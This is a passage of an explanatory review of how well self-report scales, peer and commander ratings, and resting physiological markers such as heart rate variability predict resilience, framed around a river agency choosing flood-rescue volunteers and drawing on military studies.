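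The figure of 0.91 may slightly understate how well the scale predicts. The researchers had excluded everyone with a history of disorder, which removed many low scorers. They had also adjusted for childhood maltreatment, which is associated with lower scores and may do harm partly by making people less resilient. The scale had only five questions. A longer scale given to a more varied group might predict better, though nothing in the study suggests it would do much better.

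Soldiers in the study who had already deployed at least twice had 0.71 times the odds of a new disorder compared with those on their first deployment. The resilience score would have to rise by about 3.6 standard deviations, more than two thirds of its range, to match that difference. Because the analysis left out anyone who had ever had a disorder, these veterans had been to war twice or more and stayed well. That record was direct evidence of the resilience a proxy is meant to measure, and it predicted how they would fare on the next deployment better than their self-ratings did.

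A common conversion, which treats disorder as the far end of a continuous scale of distress, turns the odds ratios of 0.65 and 0.91 into correlations of about 0.23 and 0.05. If the river agency chose its 200 flood-rescue volunteers from 10,000 residents using a measure that correlated 0.05 with resilience, about 110 of them would be more resilient than the typical resident, compared with about 100 if it chose by lottery.

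Even 110 is too high, because people rate themselves so highly. The soldiers about to deploy averaged 14.75 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 4.31, so a perfect score was only 1.2 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Because scores stop at 20, the agency could not tell its best candidates apart, and the number would fall to about 105.

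### Bonanno's objection

George Bonanno has concluded that resilience questionnaires have virtually no predictive utility. Bonanno, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out the evidence in *Resilience and Disaster*. They think a scale should be tested on whether it predicts who will stay stable and healthy after a potentially traumatic event, but they know of no study that has tried this. They therefore use an easier test, which is whether the scale predicts later mental health better than earlier mental health does. The comparison with earlier mental health is needed because people who are depressed this year are more likely than others to be depressed next year, so even a scale that measured only current mood would seem to predict the future.

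The scales they review fail this easier test. Researchers had given them to military peacekeepers before deployment, to police trainees before active duty, to a representative sample of Israelis before a wave of attacks in 2015, and to serving police officers. In each case, the scale added nothing useful to predictions based on initial mental health. In another study, people happened to complete two resilience scales before the COVID-19 pandemic, and neither score predicted how strongly they reacted to stress eight months later.

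A laboratory experiment in the same review gives another reason to be suspicious of self-reports. Students filled in a personality questionnaire and then, with little time to prepare, gave a talk to supposed experts who would judge whether they were fit for university. Students who scored as resilient reported little distress before or after the talk, but their physiological and nonverbal signs of stress rose, as everyone else's did. The experimenters suggested that the resilient personality might be just a "self-deception artifact". That is a strong conclusion to draw from one talk, and a person whose heart races but who feels fine afterwards might reasonably count as resilient. Still, the experiment shows that two self-reports can agree with each other but not with the body's signs of stress.

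*Trajectories of Mental Distress and Resilience During the COVID-19 Pandemic* followed healthcare workers and found that those who scored higher on a short resilience scale were less anxious and depressed when they took it. But the scores changed during the pandemic and did not predict the course of a worker's distress. The researchers wondered whether a resilience scale has any advantage over asking people how distressed they are.

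The Army study conflicts with Bonanno and colleagues on the narrow question of whether a self-report scale can predict anything at all. It found an effect whose interval excludes zero. It is not among the studies they count, and it comes close to meeting their condition, because every soldier in the prediction analysis started without a history of disorder.

The conflict is small, though, because a study needs about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an r of 0.05. A study of a few hundred police officers would usually miss an effect that small. So the Army study can still be right even though the smaller studies didn't detect the effect.

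Bezdjian, Schneider and colleagues (2017) gave the Connor-Davidson scale to 53,692 US Air Force trainees. *Resilience in the United States Air Force* reports that scores at the start of service predicted both who left and who received a mental health diagnosis within six months. Those predictions were statistically significant, but in a sample that large a correlation of 0.01 would be too. Trainees who were already unwell when they arrived could also account for part of the link with diagnosis, because they may have scored low at the start and been diagnosed later.

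In practice, Campbell-Sills and Bonanno would give the agency much the same advice about individuals. Based on the Army study's figures, a soldier with the lowest possible score would have a risk of about 30%, and one with the highest a risk of about 22%. The best guess is that either soldier will stay well, whatever his score. Campbell-Sills and colleagues call the effect modest and propose using the scale alongside known risk factors. Bonanno attributes the weakness to the fact that no trait or habit helps in every situation. If so, better wording would not do much to fix it.

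### When the answers have consequences

A candidate for the rescue team has more to gain by exaggerating than the soldiers and students in these studies did. Occupational psychologists have studied for years how this incentive affects answers to personality questionnaires, which work the same way as resilience scales.

Validity falls because some candidates exaggerate more than others, which changes their ranking, and because scores bunch together at the top. Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis of 20 studies that tested the same people both as job applicants and when little was at stake. People scored moderately higher as applicants, and their scores varied slightly less.

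Loy, Christiansen and colleagues (2025) combined many such studies in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*. In matched samples, the average validity was 0.27 when little was at stake and 0.12 when a job was at stake. By the selection formula, taking the top 10% then yields a gain of 0.21 standard deviations, compared with the 0.47 expected from the low-stakes validity. An employer who relied on a trial with existing staff would therefore expect more than twice the benefit it got. The gap was smaller in unmatched studies, which are far more numerous, with a validity of 0.17 at low stakes and 0.13 at high stakes.

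Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, found a smaller loss of validity than Loy did. They used 80 pairs of samples, each with one group answering honestly and one with a motive to impress. The second group were real applicants in 25 pairs and people instructed to fake in the other 55. Depending on the trait, the tests kept between 64% and 72% of their validity, whereas Loy's matched samples imply that they keep only 44%. The losses were largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability. This is a problem for the river agency, because emotional stability is the closest of the usual personality traits to resilience.

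*Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* compared staff and applicants at two large financial institutions, with samples of 2,942 and 2,880, and found no significant difference in validity. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) reviewed the field in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* and concluded that faking lowers validity but leaves enough to be useful. It seems fairly well established that faking lowers validity, but not by how much.

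In an experiment reported in *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* (Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, 2021), faking appeared to raise the validity of ordinary rating scales artificially, even as the scores became worse measures of the intended traits. One possible explanation is that candidates who can work out what an employer wants to hear are also good at working out what the employer wants done. An employer hiring for office work may not care whether the test detects the intended trait or this skill. An agency that sends people into floods would care, because skill at reading a questionnaire is unlikely to keep anyone steady during a rescue.

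The main caution about the whole literature is that its criterion is mostly job performance, often a manager's rating, and seldom how people fare in hardship. The percentages may therefore not carry over to hardship. If they do, a scale that starts at the Army's 0.05 would keep 64% to 72% of it, or about 0.03 to 0.04.

### Making people choose

A *forced-choice* questionnaire is designed to prevent exaggeration by making it impossible to claim every virtue. On an ordinary scale, a candidate can strongly agree that she stays calm in a crisis, keeps her promises and gets on with everyone. On a forced-choice version, she must choose which of those three statements is most like her. If they all sound equally good, no choice is obviously more impressive, so she has little reason not to answer truthfully.

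Early results suggest that forced-choice tests resist faking very well. In their meta-analysis, *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), Cao and Drasgow found that scores on these tests were on average only 0.06 standard deviations higher when something was at stake. The tests resisted faking best when their designers had matched the statements for how flattering they were. But scores rose more on traits relevant to the job than on other traits.

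*Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) is a more direct comparison, using only studies that measured the same traits in both formats. Its results are less encouraging. When people faked, forced-choice scores rose by 0.41 standard deviations and ordinary scores by 0.75. For traits that were desirable in the situation, the rises were 0.61 and 0.99. The averages of 0.06 and 0.41 come from different sets of studies, and the first includes many traits that applicants had no reason to inflate. A rescue team that advertises for resilient people should expect a rise nearer 0.61, because candidates will know which statement to pick.

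It is also unclear whether smaller score increases from faking mean better predictions. The 2023 comparison found that forced-choice scores kept more validity than ordinary scores when people faked. Huber and colleagues found that they did not, even though faking raised forced-choice scores much less. People in their study seemed to concentrate their faking on the traits relevant to work.

The format has another drawback for anyone who wants to measure only resilience. Each answer shows which of two or three qualities a person thinks is strongest in themselves. A resident who is unusually calm and even more unusually honest may keep choosing honesty, and so look less calm than a neighbour who has little of either quality. Statistical scoring methods can partly correct for this, but the agency has to measure several traits even if it is interested only in resilience.

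None of this would stop a programme from inflating the scores. A candidate working alone has to guess which statements count towards the score, but an instructor whose pay depends on the results can find out and tell the whole class.

### Applicants with chatbots

A chatbot can give any applicant the same help for almost nothing. In *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper two personality questionnaires, one that is easy for people to fake and a forced-choice one that is harder. The chatbots saw a job description and had to give the ideal answers. GPT-4 did better on both questionnaires than students with the same instructions.

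Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, later found less of an advantage for ChatGPT. They ran two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. This time the fakers also had to get past two detectors, one meant to flag people who claim improbable virtues and the other to flag people who exaggerate how familiar they are with a list of things. ChatGPT did not consistently beat the adults unless the researchers coached it. Coaching made it less likely to exaggerate its knowledge, but hardly changed how virtuous it claimed to be. Chatbots have improved a great deal since, so these results probably understate how much one could now help an applicant fake.

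If applicants were using chatbots widely and successfully, average scores should have risen after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Dabdoub and Pool (2026), in *Testing After ChatGPT*, looked for such a rise in large archives of real job applicants' results on two cognitive tests and one personality test. The changes were close to zero and inconsistent in direction. Dabdoub and Pool also looked at age, since younger people use chatbots more, and still found no meaningful sign of widespread cheating.

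Scores on the personality test may have stayed flat because applicants never needed a chatbot's help. Anyone can see that a future paramedic should claim to stay calm under pressure. If people already fake about as well as an uncoached chatbot, giving them one changes little. That doesn't explain the flat scores on the cognitive tests, where a chatbot could supply answers that applicants don't know. Those scores suggest that few applicants were cheating this way, at least in the period the archives cover.

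A flat average is less reassuring to someone who wants only the very best scorers. Suppose 2% of applicants use a chatbot and each gains two standard deviations on a test with no ceiling. The average rises by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is easy to miss, but those applicants make up about a third of everyone above the old cut-off for the top 2%. Chatbot users could fill the agency's 200 places while the valley's average hardly changed.

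### The Global Assessment Tool

The US Army's yearly questionnaire, the Global Assessment Tool, is the clearest case of an institution using self-report scores both to learn about its people and to judge its efforts to improve them. It asks soldiers about things like coping, optimism, adaptability, family support and trust in the organisation.

There is evidence that answers to the questionnaire predict later mental health problems. Shen, Arkes and Lester (2017), in *Association between baseline psychological attributes and mental health outcomes*, studied 63,186 soldiers who had completed it before their first deployment. They compared 14 psychological attributes with the results of mental health screening after the soldiers came home. The 5% of soldiers with the highest predicted risk included 31% of those who later screened positive for depression and 27% of those who screened positive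 for PTSD. The researchers concluded that such a questionnaire, given early in a career, can predict later problems, help match people to work and save money.

This result looks far better than the five-question scale's 0.91, but the two studies tested different things. Shen and colleagues combined many attributes, and depression at the start was the one most strongly linked to both later depression and later PTSD. Campbell-Sills's group had excluded soldiers with any such history. Much of the tool's success may therefore come from finding people who are already struggling. An army would want to find those people whether or not the questionnaire measures resilience.

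The limits of self-report matter a good deal when the score has to show that training works. The Army's 2011 evaluation of its resilience training relied on self-reports. The psychologists Roy Eidelson and Stephen Soldz objected in 2012 that it had not measured PTSD, depression or other disorders, although validated tests for them existed. Their objection is a good one, because the training teaches coping skills and soldiers then report on a questionnaire how they cope. A soldier who has taken the course knows the vocabulary and the approved answers, whether or not he will behave any differently under fire. He may also sincerely believe that he copes better, as most of the soldiers back from Afghanistan did.

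Using any of these scales to measure change raises a more basic problem. *Systematic comparison of resilience scales using retrospective reports*, which examined several of them with South African data, had no information on whether the same people would score similarly if they answered again, and noted that this would be important for measuring a programme's effect. If scores drift on their own, as they did among the healthcare workers in the pandemic, a rise after a course is little evidence that the course worked unless it is compared with the change in a similar group who did not take it.

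The Army's researchers later examined mental and behavioural health as well as questionnaire scores, which partly answers the critics' complaint (Harms, Herian and colleagues, 2013, *The Comprehensive Soldier and Family Fitness Program Evaluation*). They did this partly by mediation analysis, which breaks an effect into steps. In a case like this, it tests whether training is associated with higher scores, and then whether higher scores are associated with fewer health problems. If both hold, the training appears to have worked through the trait.

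The second step is the doubtful one, because it is again a correlation among soldiers whose scores differ for many reasons. A unit with good officers may take the training more seriously and so report higher scores, and it may also have fewer heavy drinkers, even if what the scores measure has no effect on drinking. A better test would randomly assign units to the training and compare their health directly, ignoring the questionnaire. The health outcome would still need to be chosen carefully, because stigma discourages some soldiers from seeking a diagnosis. A course that made them more eager to appear strong could reduce diagnoses without making anyone healthier.

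## Ratings by peers and superiors

The agency could ask a foreman or a neighbour about a resident instead of asking the resident. They have less to gain from a flattering answer than a candidate for the rescue team does, and may have noticed things the candidate has not. Armies have long used such opinions, and a few researchers have compared them with behaviour in combat.

### How institutions collect and pool opinions

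In *Peer Ratings as Predictors of Success in Military Aviation*, Wahlberg, Boyles and Boyd list three forms of peer evaluation. In a *rating*, each rater gives every person a score on a fixed scale. In a *ranking*, the rater puts everyone in order. In a *nomination*, the rater names only a few people, usually the best and sometimes the worst.

Downey (1976), in *Associate Nominations in the U.S. Army Officer Training Environment*, describes a nomination system on the Army's Ranger course, about eight weeks of combat training. Each soldier named the eight members of his platoon he would most like to serve with in combat and the eight he would least like to serve with. A favourable nomination counted 7 points, an unfavourable one 1 point, and no nomination 4 points. A soldier's score was the average across everyone else in the platoon. In a platoon of 41, a man with 25 favourable nominations,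 3 unfavourable ones and 12 abstentions scored

(25 × 7 + 12 × 4 + 3 × 1) / 40 = 5.65

Raters seem to make finer distinctions when they have to choose among their peers. Schwarzwald, Koslowsky and Mager-Bibi (1999), in *Peer ratings versus peer nominations during training*, collected both ratings and nominations from 133 women training to lead platoons in the Israeli army. The nominations separated professional qualities from social ones, while the ratings combined them into a single impression. Nominations also better predicted how the women later performed as platoon leaders.

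Whatever form is used, a single person's rating is not very reliable. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined data on 44,178 people from 263 samples. When two raters judged the same person, their ratings correlated on average between 0.32 and 0.43, depending on the trait. For emotional stability, the trait nearest to resilience, the correlation was 0.33, and 0.28 when the raters were work colleagues.

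Averaging several raters helps because errors peculiar to one of them, such as a grudge or a single bad afternoon together, largely cancel, as random errors do in a village's average. If two single raters correlate at r₁, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

The reliability of an average of k ratings is how closely it would match the average from another k raters of the same kind. A single colleague's rating has a reliability of 0.28, so the average of four colleagues' ratings has a reliability of 0.61, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.80.

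The formula fits real data quite well. *The Characterization and Prediction of Soldier Performance During Routine Service* (Dover, 2002) reviews US Army research from the Korean War in which several superiors rated each enlisted soldier's performance in combat. On one scale, reliability was 0.63 with two ratings, 0.72 with three and 0.79 with four. Given the 0.63 for two ratings, the formula predicts 0.72 for three and 0.77 for four.

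Using more raters does not remove errors they all share. If a whole village mistakes loudness for courage, ten villagers will agree on the wrong man. Connelly and Ones found that strangers agree about someone's conscientiousness almost as much as work colleagues do (0.28 against 0.32), and they think this partly reflects common stereotypes. High reliability is necessary for a good rating, but it does not show that the raters are right.

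### Observers compared with self-reports

Other people's ratings predict success at school and work better than self-reports do. Connelly and Ones found these correlations between a single observer's ratings and academic achievement, after correcting for unreliable grades. The two figures for self-reports come from two earlier reviews.

| Trait | One observer | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.41 | 0.25 and 0.18 |
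| Emotional stability | 0.27 | 0.22 and 0.00 |

By the formula above, using four raters would raise the figure for emotional stability from 0.27 to about 0.38. Connelly and Ones estimate that it would reach 0.46 if all disagreement between raters were averaged out.

They found the same pattern for job performance, where observers' ratings predicted substantially better than self-ratings and improved predictions based on self-ratings. They left out cases in which one supervisor had rated both an employee's personality and performance, because a supervisor who likes someone may score them highly on both. *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits* (Oh, Wang and Mount, 2011) also found that observers' ratings predicted job performance better than self-reports did. Adding observers' ratings to self-reports improved the predictions, but adding self-reports to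 observers' ratings did not meaningfully improve them.

These results should encourage the agency, though they come from exams and office work rather than floods. Emotional stability is also harder to see than most traits, since people seldom share their worries and self-doubt with a colleague. How well a rater agrees with a person's self-rating depends far more on closeness than on time spent together. For conscientiousness, a relative's rating correlates 0.42 with the person's own and a friend's 0.38, but a work colleague's only 0.18, not much above a stranger's 0.13. The people who know a candidate best are therefore often those with the most reason to rate them generously.

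### Ratings compared with combat

During the Lebanon War, a team of Israeli army psychologists reached units between a day and a week after combat. They asked each soldier's immediate commander how far he had stayed calm, shown courage, completed his part of the mission and so on. For 95 of these soldiers, Dover also had a commander's ratings from routine service. The routine ratings generally correlated between 0.40 and 0.50 with the combat ratings.

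In the Korean War studies that Dover reviews, superiors answered a single question about a soldier's performance in combat. One study followed 43 graduates of West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The best predictor of their combat performance was a score that combined the opinions of fellow cadets and supervising officers.

| Predictor | People studied | Correlation with rated combat performance |
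|---|---|---|
| Israeli commanders' ratings in routine service | 95 soldiers | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| West Point ratings by peers and officers | 43 graduates | 0.52 |
| West Point final graduation score | The same 43 | 0.43 |
| West Point mathematics grade | The same 43 | 0.01 |
| Three aptitude tests | 718 to 773 soldiers | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Years of schooling | 5,000 soldiers | 0.08 |

In Korea, the Army also tried two questionnaires on which soldiers described themselves. Neither correlated significantly with combat performance, and revising the scoring produced inconsistent results.

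At a correlation of 0.45, about 177 of the agency's 200 rescue volunteers would be better than the typical resident, against about 110 with the five-question scale from the Afghanistan study. But the two figures measure different things, because the Afghanistan study recorded who later developed a mental disorder, while the combat studies recorded who had fought well. A soldier can be steady under fire and fall ill six months later. The combat studies are therefore evidence about courage and performance under pressure, but provide little evidence about resilience in the sense of staying well.

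Both of the high correlations come from small samples. With 43 people, a correlation of 0.52 has a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.71. With 95 people, 0.45 has an interval from about 0.27 to 0.60. Chance alone is unlikely to explain either result, and even the lower end of each interval is above the correlations for the aptitude tests. But the estimates are too imprecise for a selection system to rely on their exact values.

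Dover used different commanders to rate the 95 soldiers in the two settings, which rules out a more serious worry, that the correlation shows only that a commander had not changed his mind. When the same commander gave both scores, on a questionnaire filled in after combat, a soldier's score for conduct in the fighting correlated 0.80 with his score for skill, discipline, promotion prospects and performance *before* the fighting. Some of that correlation must be real, since good soldiers tend to be good at several things, but much of the gap between 0.80 and 0.45 is probably *halo*, the tendency of a rater's general impression to colour every answer.

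Using a second commander prevents one commander's overall impression of a soldier from influencing both ratings, but it doesn't remove a bias that both commanders share. If Israeli commanders in general overrate confident soldiers, those soldiers will score well both in barracks and after a battle. The second commander may also have heard about the soldier's reputation, and had often seen him at work before the battle.

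Another error works in the opposite direction and lowers the correlation, because one commander's opinion of a battle is a noisy measurement. If the Israeli combat ratings were about as reliable as a single Korean War rating (roughly 0.46), the routine ratings would correlate about 0.45/√0.46, or 0.66, with a combat rating free of such noise. The real figure could be well above or well below 0.45. Finding out would take a record of what soldiers did under fire that did not depend on a superior's opinion, and none of these studies had one.

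The individual questions are more informative than the overall figure. The routine ratings that best predicted combat performance were for being a good soldier overall, initiative, teamwork and finishing tasks. Punctuality and obedience to regulations were among the weakest predictors. Commanders also answered a direct question in the routine questionnaire about whether a soldier could be relied upon in combat. Their answers were not among the best predictors, even though many Israeli commanders had combat experience. Commanders seem to have been better at reporting a soldier's past behaviour than at imagining how he would act in combat.

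Dover also notes that the routine ratings were relatively poor predictors of whether a soldier stayed calm and whether the fighting impaired how he functioned. Dover suggests that commanders may lack a common standard for judging these things. Staying calm and continuing to function are close to what the agency most wants to know about someone it sends out in a boat.

### What the raters had already seen

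Filling in a rating form exposes no one to hardship, but the rater may already have seen the person being rated go through plenty of it.

Zazanis and Lappin (1998), in *Predicting Performance Ratings Using Motivational Antecedents*, studied 239 soldiers in the first phase of the US Special Forces qualification course, 25 days of land navigation and tactics. At the end, 8 to 12 peers and one trainer rated each soldier. The peers' ratings were reliable. Agreement between two halves of each soldier's peer raters ranged from 0.71 to 0.85, depending on the quality rated.

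Those peers knew each other well enough to judge, having just spent more than three weeks training together, much of it in the field. All of them had also passed a 21-day selection course that assessed fitness, leadership and teamwork, so the weakest candidates had already left. Among the 151 soldiers with full data, 31% had also completed the Ranger course. Zazanis and Lappin scored each soldier's experience from his rank, any time in a combat branch and whether he had qualified as a Ranger. Soldiers with more experience received better ratings from both peers and trainers. The soldiers' answers to personality questionnaires did not correlate significantly with the ratings.

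Peer rankings from the selection course have also predicted the final results of Special Forces training better than staff ratings did. But the peers formed their opinions during one ordeal and the rankings predicted performance in the next, so this does not show that people can judge toughness in someone they have only seen at ease.

Connelly and Ones use a model by the psychologist David Funder to explain why that would be difficult. For a rater to judge a trait accurately, the person being rated must first do something that expresses it. The rater must then be in a position to see it, notice it and interpret it correctly. With resilience, the first step may never happen. If a resident has never had anything to recover from, her neighbours have never seen her recover, and asking more of them does not help.

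When raters know how someone coped with hardship, their ratings partly describe the very behaviour the agency wants to predict. This makes the ratings valuable for selection, because the agency can use what people learned from past hardship without causing any more. A neighbour who watched a woman organise the sandbags in the last flood knows something about her that she could not show on a questionnaire. But raters have this knowledge about only some people. Two equally steady residents will get different ratings if only one has been flooded, and a newcomer may get no useful rating.

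Dover's results suggest that this explanation is incomplete, since initiative and finishing one's work are visible on quiet days too. If these traits predict conduct in battle, a rater may not need to have seen any hardship. However, routine service in a combat unit is harder than most civilian jobs, so it is unclear how quiet those days were. A cleaner test would compare soldiers' performance in combat with earlier ratings from people who had known them only in comfortable conditions.

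### Ways to push a rating up

When observers do the rating, candidates cannot fake their own answers. But candidates can try to influence their raters, and raters may misreport to serve their own interests.

*Inflation* is the simplest problem. The Special Forces peers gave their comrades an average of 3.47 out of 5 for overall performance, while the trainers gave the same soldiers 3.01. Dover found that commanders were lenient too. As with self-reports, inflation harms selection when some people inflate more than others, or when scores bunch at the top.

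The usual remedy is to force raters to spread people out. Nominations do this, and so did the form that Ranger squad members used to rate each other. Each soldier had to place his squad-mates within an imagined group of 40, with no more than two in the top ten and no ties, and justify each placing in two or three written sentences. Schwarzwald and colleagues got better predictions from nominations, which is some evidence that forcing a choice works.

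But the remedy makes the score useless as a target for a whole population. In Downey's platoon of 41, every soldier gives eight 7s, eight 1s and twenty-four 4s, so the platoon's average is always 4, even if a course makes all 41 soldiers braver. The agency could use nominations to choose its rescue team but not to show the government that resilience has risen. For that it would need ratings on a fixed scale, which raters can inflate.

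*Friendship* can also bias ratings. Downey's data are somewhat reassuring. The Army changed the membership of the platoons between the three phases of the course, yet soldiers' scores in different phases still correlated between 0.73 and 0.79. A man who owed his score to a few friends would probably have lost it when he moved. Charm may still have raised some scores, since a man who was popular everywhere would have kept his. Excluding friends would be a mistake because they are better informed than colleagues, so pooling their ratings with those of other raters seems wiser.

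Pooling also limits the effect of *mutual favours*. If two soldiers in a platoon of 41 agree to nominate each other when they would otherwise have abstained, each gains 3/40 of a point, or 0.075, on a scale from 1 to 7. If eight soldiers all agree to nominate one another, each gains about half a point, and they can use their unfavourable nominations to lower eight rivals by 0.6 points each. In a team of five, a pact could determine the ratings. Large groups and secret ballots should make pacts harder to organise, but none of these studies tested whether they do.

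Supervisors also get a poor view of how people normally behave. Zazanis and Lappin cite the argument that employees are more likely to work at their best when a supervisor is watching. Peers see more of how they behave the rest of the time. On the Ranger course, 62% of officers thought that their squad-mates' reports were a good guide to potential performance in combat, but only 22% thought the same of grades from the tactical officers who supervised them. The tactical officers' grades correlated only 0.17 with the platoon's nominations in the first phase and 0.29 in the second. These figures show that peers and supervisors saw different things, but not who was right.

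If peers' opinions count, candidates will perform for their peers. The best defence is probably observing candidates for longer, because it is easy to seem generous and calm for an afternoon but harder through weeks of cold and broken sleep. Unfortunately for the agency, this defence works best in hard conditions.

It is less clear how much ratings deteriorate when the stakes rise than how much questionnaires do. On the Ranger course, the platoon nominations were for research, while the squad reports counted towards a soldier's result. The two correlated between 0.67 and 0.78 in each phase. This suggests that consequences did not ruin the squad reports, but a soldier's squad-mates also belonged to his platoon, so many of the same people contributed to both.

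Three quarters of the officers thought that such ratings could predict performance in combat, but only 30% agreed that they should count towards promotion, and half did not want them on their record. Downey attributes this reluctance to a general anxiety about being evaluated. The officers may also have expected colleagues to distort one another's scores once careers depended on them.

Ratings can mislead in further ways when a programme exists to raise them. An instructor who rates his own trainees before and after a course has an interest in reporting improvement, and even an honest instructor may see improvement because he expects it. The agency could follow Dover and use different raters, ideally people who do not know which residents took the course. That would deal with the instructor's bias, but not with a course that teaches residents to look helpful. If volunteers learn to speak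 firmly, arrive early and take charge of meetings, their neighbours may sincerely rate them higher without having seen whether they are also steadier in a boat at night.

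## Physiological markers taken at rest

A heart recording or a blood test avoids the main weakness of questionnaires and ratings because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the person. Carnevali, Koenig and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomic and Brain Morphological Predictors of Stress Resilience*, argue that this makes such measurements less prone to manipulation. The agency could collect them in a few minutes from people sitting quietly in a village hall. Heart rate variability is the leading candidate, and researchers have tested whether it predicts how soldiers fare after going to war.

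### What heart rate variability is

A resting heart does not beat at perfectly even intervals. The gaps between five beats might be 800, 850, 790 and 860 milliseconds, and *heart rate variability* is the amount by which such gaps vary. One common index takes the change from each gap to the next (here 50, −60 and 70 milliseconds), squares the changes, averages them and takes the square root:

√((50² + 60² + 70²) / 3) ≈ 61 milliseconds

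The sympathetic nerves speed the heart up, and the vagus nerve slows it down. At rest the vagus has more influence, and its effect rises and falls with each breath, so large variation in the heart's rhythm at rest is a rough sign of strong vagal control. Carnevali and colleagues describe how regions at the front of the brain restrain the circuits that speed up the heart. When activity in those regions is disrupted, the heart beats faster and its variability falls. In theory, high variability at rest reflects a brain that is good at adjusting the body's response to the situation, and so at calming the body once a danger has passed.

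Some evidence fits the theory. People with higher heart rate variability tend to report more optimism, more active ways of coping and less trouble managing their emotions. Variability is lower than usual in people with PTSD, depression or anxiety disorders, but most of the research on these disorders compared patients with healthy people, so it cannot show whether the low variability came before the illness. *The Relevance of Heart Rate Variability for Hypnotherapy and Psychotherapy* (2026) also links low variability to diabetes, heart disease, high blood pressure and cancer, so a low reading in an elderly valley resident could be due to heart disease.

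### 2,160 Marines before combat

Researchers need readings from before the hardship to find out which comes first. The Marine Resiliency Study took them from US Marines one to two months before a combat deployment. Each man rested for five minutes while a light sensor on his finger detected his pulse. *Association of Predeployment Heart Rate Variability With Risk of Postdeployment Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (Minassian, Maihofer and colleagues, 2015) covers 2,160 men, 84 of whom had developed PTSD when clinicians assessed them four to six months after their return.

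Men with a higher ratio of slow to fast variation in heart rate were more likely to develop PTSD, with an odds ratio of 1.47 (95% interval 1.10 to 1.98) after allowing for how much combat they had seen. Researchers often read a high ratio as a sign that the vagus nerve has relatively little influence on the heart.

Judging how well the marker would work as a screening test requires counting the men with a high marker ratio and checking what happened to them, because an odds ratio does not show this.

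| | Developed PTSD | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ratio (flagged) | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| No high ratio (not flagged) | 78 | 2,044 | 2,122 |
| Total | 84 | 2,076 | 2,160 |

The flagged men developed PTSD at about four times the rate of the others (16% compared with 3.7%), but the test flagged so few men that it identified only 6 of the 84 cases, or 7%. If the Marines had kept all 38 flagged men at home, the rate of PTSD among those who went would have fallen from 3.9% to 3.7%, and 32 men who did not develop PTSD would have stayed behind. The 16% figure is also uncertain because it is based on only six cases, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 30%.

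A lower cut-off would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms. If the test flagged the top 10%, or 216 men, and their risk was twice that of everyone else, it would catch about 15 of the 84 cases and raise about 200 false alarms. Most people do not develop PTSD even after combat, so a test has to separate those who will from those who won't very sharply before most of its alarms are correct.

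Carnevali and colleagues note that critics also question whether the ratio measures the balance between the two sets of nerves, particularly when researchers do not account for breathing. Breathing once every ten seconds shifts much of the variation caused by breathing into the slow band, which raises the ratio even in someone who is calm. Fast variation on its own is a more direct measure of vagal control, but it did not significantly predict PTSD in the Marines. Minassian and colleagues thought there might have been too few cases to detect a link. That is possible, but the theory still lacks support from the measure that should provide the strongest evidence for it.

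### The National Guard study

A second project, Warriors Achieving Resilience, followed soldiers in the Virginia Army National Guard. *Identification of and At-Risk Interventions for Pre-Deployment Psychophysiologic Predictors* (Pyne and Stanley, 2014) reports on 283 soldiers who had usable heart readings and answered a PTSD questionnaire three months after coming home. The quarter with the lowest heart rate variability had 3.6 times the odds of scoring above the threshold for possible PTSD, compared with the quarter with the highest. Only 141 people were in this comparison, and the 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 12.4, so the true difference could be negligible or very large.

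In a later analysis of 343 soldiers by Pyne, Constans and colleagues, low variability in the fast band predicted worse symptoms after deployment, but only in soldiers who had more symptoms before they left. That might help an army decide which of these soldiers to watch, but it would not help the river agency choose among 200 healthy volunteers.

The two projects do not really confirm each other, since fast variation predicted nothing in the Marines and predicted symptoms only in some of the Guard soldiers. When researchers can choose among several indices, one of them will sometimes reach significance by chance. Conditions were also poor, because Pyne and Stanley had to fit their measurements around a demanding training schedule, and some soldiers took the tests in the early hours of the morning. The heart readings were objective, but they were compared with symptoms reported on a questionnaire.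 Carnevali and colleagues add that soldiers recognise this questionnaire as a screen for PTSD, so some may have hidden their symptoms.

### Blood, hair and gaze

*Assessment of Plasma C-Reactive Protein as a Biomarker of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Risk* (Eraly, Nievergelt and colleagues, 2014) reports blood tests from the Marine study. The tests measured C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, in about 2,600 men who were about to deploy. A tenfold higher level was associated with 1.50 times the odds of PTSD three months after return (95% interval 1.02 to 2.22). This is an odds ratio of 1.25 per standard deviation, or a correlation of about 0.12 (interval about 0.01 to 0.24) by the conversion applied earlier to the soldiers' self-ratings. Symptoms before deployment predicted PTSD far better, with an odds ratio of 2.30 per standard deviation.

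Hair stores a record of the stress hormone cortisol over weeks or months. Gillam, Godbole and colleagues (2023), in *Neurologic Injury-Related Predisposing Factors of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, report a finding that soldiers with *less* cortisol in their hair before deployment had more PTSD symptoms afterwards. They also point out that nobody has identified a level that separates people at risk from the rest, so the measure has little practical use.

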